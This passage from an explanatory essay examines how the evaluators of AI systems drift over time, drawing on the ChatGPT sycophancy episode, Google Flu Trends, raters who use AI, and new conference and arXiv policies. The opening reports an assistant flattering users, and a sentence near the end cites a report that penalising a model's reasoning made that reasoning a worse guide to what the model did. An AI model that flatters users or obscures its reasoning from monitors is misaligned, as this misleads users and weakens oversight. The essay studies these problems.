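OpenAI also reported an input shift, with people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Flattery could do much more harm when someone asks about leaving a marriage than when they ask about a draft email. Earlier versions of ChatGPT may have encouraged these personal requests, since Shi and colleagues found that talking to an AI about an emotional experience made people more willing to do so again. User growth could also have increased the requests, and OpenAI gave no figures.

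OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and to give more weight to expert testers, who might notice faults that OpenAI does not yet know to test for. It did not say whether it had removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal or reduced its weight.

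### Google Flu Trends

A model can also lose accuracy because the company that built it changes a different product. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated how common flu was from how often people searched for certain terms. Google designed it to predict the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would report. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the CDC's figures. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu.

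Researchers suspected that Google's search engine was itself changing what people searched for. According to BuzzFeed News' *What If Google Can't Predict Flu Outbreaks?*, Google began in February 2012 to show possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough or fever. Someone with a cold might then search for flu.

To see how this could double the estimates, suppose that half of the people with flu search for it, as do 5% of people with colds. Google fits its model in a week with 2,000 flu cases and 10,000 colds, so 1,500 searches come to mean 2,000 cases. If the suggested diagnoses then raise the share among people with colds to 20%, the same amount of illness produces 3,000 searches. The numbers are invented, but the example also shows how the model could go wrong without any change to the search engine:

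| Situation | Flu cases | Colds | Flu searches | Estimated flu cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week used to fit the model | 2,000 | 10,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Same illness, with suggested diagnoses | 2,000 | 10,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 |
| Less flu, original search engine | 500 | 10,000 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Flu outbreak outside the cold season | 2,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,333 |

The last two rows illustrate a second explanation. Lazer and colleagues described the first version of Google Flu Trends as "part flu detector, part winter detector" because some of its search terms followed the season rather than the disease. Live Science's *Data Fail! How Google Flu Trends Fell Way Short* recounts that this version missed the 2009 H1N1 outbreak, which came outside the usual flu season. The model therefore had a serious fault before the search engine started suggesting diagnoses.

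The best evidence for the search-engine explanation is that Flu Trends' errors closely tracked searches for flu treatments and for how to tell a cold from flu, according to lecture notes on the paper from the University of Nebraska–Lincoln. People with colds would make the second kind of search if Google had just suggested that they might have flu. But alarming news coverage could produce the same pattern, and outsiders could not rerun the model because Google never published its 45 search terms. In a post that The Living Library reproduced, Lazer called the search algorithm only the "likely culprit".

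If the explanation is right, this was an input shift that Google caused. It differs from the cases in performative prediction because it could happen without the flu estimates influencing anyone. The company behind the writing assistant could make the same mistake by adding a menu of suggested requests, which would change what people ask for even if the policy stayed the same.

Lazer and colleagues calculated that Google could have repaired much of the damage by adding recent CDC data and continually recalibrating the model. Recalibrating once would not be enough. In the example, halving every estimate corrects the second row. But in a later week with 500 flu cases and 10,000 colds, people would make 2,250 flu searches, and the halved estimate would be 1,500 cases, three times the true number. Google revised the model, but members of Lazer's team wrote, in an article that infoDOCKET (2015)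 excerpted, that it repeatedly worked well for two or three years, then failed and was substantially revised again.

Google could recalibrate against the CDC's reports, which were a good standard because changes to its search engine had little effect on them. An AI company usually has to recalibrate against new ratings from people whom its assistant may already have influenced.

### Raters who use AI

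People hired to provide new ratings may use a language model to produce them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated from the workers' text and keystrokes that 33% to 46% had used a language model. In a later experiment by the same group, about 30% of workers used one when the instructions did not mention AI. Asking workers not to use it and making copying harder cut that share by about half. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary, so raters may have less reason to use AI.

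Academic reviewers are also paid little or nothing to judge long texts. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in reviews for several AI conferences. In November 2025, *Nature* reported that Pangram, which makes AI-detection software, had classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as entirely AI-generated. These figures come from different methods, so the difference between them does not measure growth in AI use. Neither figure distinguishes reviewers who let the AI judge the paper from those who only had it polish their wording.

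Conferences have different rules on how reviewers may use language models. AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, forbids reviewers to delegate their judgement to a language model or have one write their reviews. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a theoretical computer science conference, allows reviewers to use language models to support their own judgement and asks them to disclose how they did so.

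When raters start relying on AI, the result looks like judgement shift, because the recorded verdicts on the same pair of drafts change. But the people's own opinions may be the same as before. In the earlier example, experienced readers chose the confident draft 43% of the time. If 30% of the labels instead came from an AI judge that chose it 70% of the time, the combined figure would be

$$0.7 \times 0.43 + 0.3 \times 0.70 \approx 0.51.$$

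The company would conclude that readers slightly preferred the confident draft, when most of them preferred the other one.

Ordinary quality checks could make this harder to notice. Raters who consult the same AI will agree more often, which usually suggests careful work. If that AI shares the reward model's biases, their labels will also match the reward model more often. A break test might then find no change even though human readers no longer trusted a confident tone. A company can reduce this risk by supervising some raters as they work and comparing their verdicts with everyone else's.

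### Words that AI made common

Raters and reward models also rely on clues in a text's wording, and AI has changed how often people use certain words. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak and colleagues (2025) examined more than 15 million abstracts and used each word's earlier trend to predict how common it would be in 2024. Words such as "delves" were far more common than predicted. From the size of this excess, they estimated that language models had helped write at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

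People may simply paste AI text into their writing, so speech is better evidence that they have adopted the words themselves. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT favours became abruptly more common in recorded academic talks after its release (*Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, 2024). However, some speakers may have read from scripts that ChatGPT helped to write, and vocabulary also changes without AI.

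Either way, a familiar clue becomes less informative. Suppose a word appears in 10% of AI-written texts and 1% of human ones. If half of all texts come from AI, a text containing the word has a 91% chance of being AI-written. If people pick up the word and use it in 4% of their own texts, the chance falls to 71%, but an evaluator trained on the earlier texts would still estimate 91%.

For a reward model, this begins as an input shift, because users' requests and pasted drafts contain more of these words. Readers' judgement may also shift, since people who once took an elaborate word as a sign of education may now take it as a sign that little care went into the text. Word counts measure only the first change. To measure the second, researchers would have to ask people to judge the same passages with and without the words, and repeat the test over several years.

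### When a good paper no longer shows understanding

Academic review is a clearer case of evaluators deciding that a signal has weakened. Conference committees used to assume that someone who made progress on a hard problem understood it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says that AI has made it significantly easier to write papers that make such progress without understanding the problem, the field or the reasons for studying it. In August 2026, the computer scientist Uriel Feige wrote in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that work done almost entirely by AI, and comparable in quality to papers at major conferences, was becoming more common.

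The committee responded by changing its submission requirements for the 2027 conference. Each author may appear on at most five submissions, which are public and carry the authors' names. Every paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but allow them to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

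In reward-model terms, AI first caused an output shift, since papers of a given quality now come from a wider range of authors. The new rules then deliberately changed the standard of judgement. A paper that reviewers would have accepted in 2025 could now be rejected because its author cannot explain it. Reviewers trained on earlier conferences, and a reward model trained on their decisions, would have no examples of such rejections.

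The two previous STOC conferences each received about 800 submissions. The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list showed 1,665. Submissions also rose by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences, and tripled to 60,000 at ICLR.

These counts fit the committee's explanation but don't measure how many authors understand their papers. Suppose everyone who submitted to earlier conferences understood their papers. The share of papers whose authors understand them could now be anywhere from 48%, if none of the additional papers qualify, to 100%, if AI has only helped competent researchers work faster. STOC 2027 is also part of a larger joint event, which may have attracted more papers. STOC had already offered authors AI feedback on their papers before the 2026 deadline, so 2026 was not a baseline without AI.

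The videos could provide the missing measurement if the committee published how often papers that looked strong had weak talks. Even then, it would have no videos from earlier years for comparison. Talks may also become less informative as authors learn to rehearse AI-written explanations. Live questions would be harder to prepare for, but asking them for 1,665 papers would take much more work.

The preprint server arXiv used the number of papers a person submitted as a warning sign. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that before AI there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers alone, and volunteer moderators restricted submitters who far exceeded it. That limit is now uncertain. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again within two years to 40,363.

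On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month while it works out new practices and improves its moderation tools. Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit matches moderators' available time rather than the amount of research people are doing. It is a way to protect the evaluators and doesn't replace the lost warning sign. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the submitter, so members of a large group can take turns submitting.

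AI developers can lose a signal in the same way. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which penalising a model's written reasoning made that reasoning a worse guide to what the model did.

### How often companies refresh their evaluators

AI companies could reduce these problems by updating their reward models as often as their policies, but they publish far more about the policies. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, each involving new training that included reinforcement learning. In its account of the updates, OpenAI doesn't give a schedule for retraining the reward models or say how old their labels were. It admits that its evaluations will sometimes lag behind what it learns from real use.

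Meta has been more specific, describing its weekly comparisons for Llama 2 and reporting accuracy figures for successive batches of social-chat comparisons. Those figures are useful for deciding when to retrain, but they don't show whether another company needs to relabel its old pairs.

Frequent retraining may also hide evidence of drift from the company. Each new reward model fits the latest comparisons well, so its accuracy looks steady even if readers' preferences have changed a great deal over the year. The company could reveal the accumulated change by also scoring each new batch with a frozen early reward model, which would take little extra work because it already has the new labels.

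### What observation alone cannot settle

Even good records would leave the cause of a change uncertain if several things changed at once. OpenAI gave user feedback, memory and fresher data as examples of the components in its April update. These three alone can be on or off in eight combinations. Testing each one separately and then releasing all three together covers only four combinations, or five with the original version. If the harm came from user feedback and memory acting together, those tests could not distinguish that from an interaction among all three. The update's other components made the total number of combinations larger.

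Outsiders have even less data. To separate the three shifts, they would need the request, both answers, the verdict and the date for each comparison, as well as the policy version, the instructions to raters and whether the rater used AI. Companies seldom publish such data. The Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied include dates and model names, but not which assistants the voters used elsewhere, so researchers cannot link a change in someone's verdicts to a particular assistant. Only the company can keep some users on an older version and compare their verdicts with those of users on the new one.

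The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A sudden change such as the one in April 2025 attracts complaints, and the company withdraws the update and explains what went wrong. That withdrawal was sensible, but it ended the exposure after a few days, before anyone could learn how months with a flattering assistant would change users' judgement. If users come to distrust an assistant's tone over a year of small updates, there may be no complaint to investigate or single version to withdraw.
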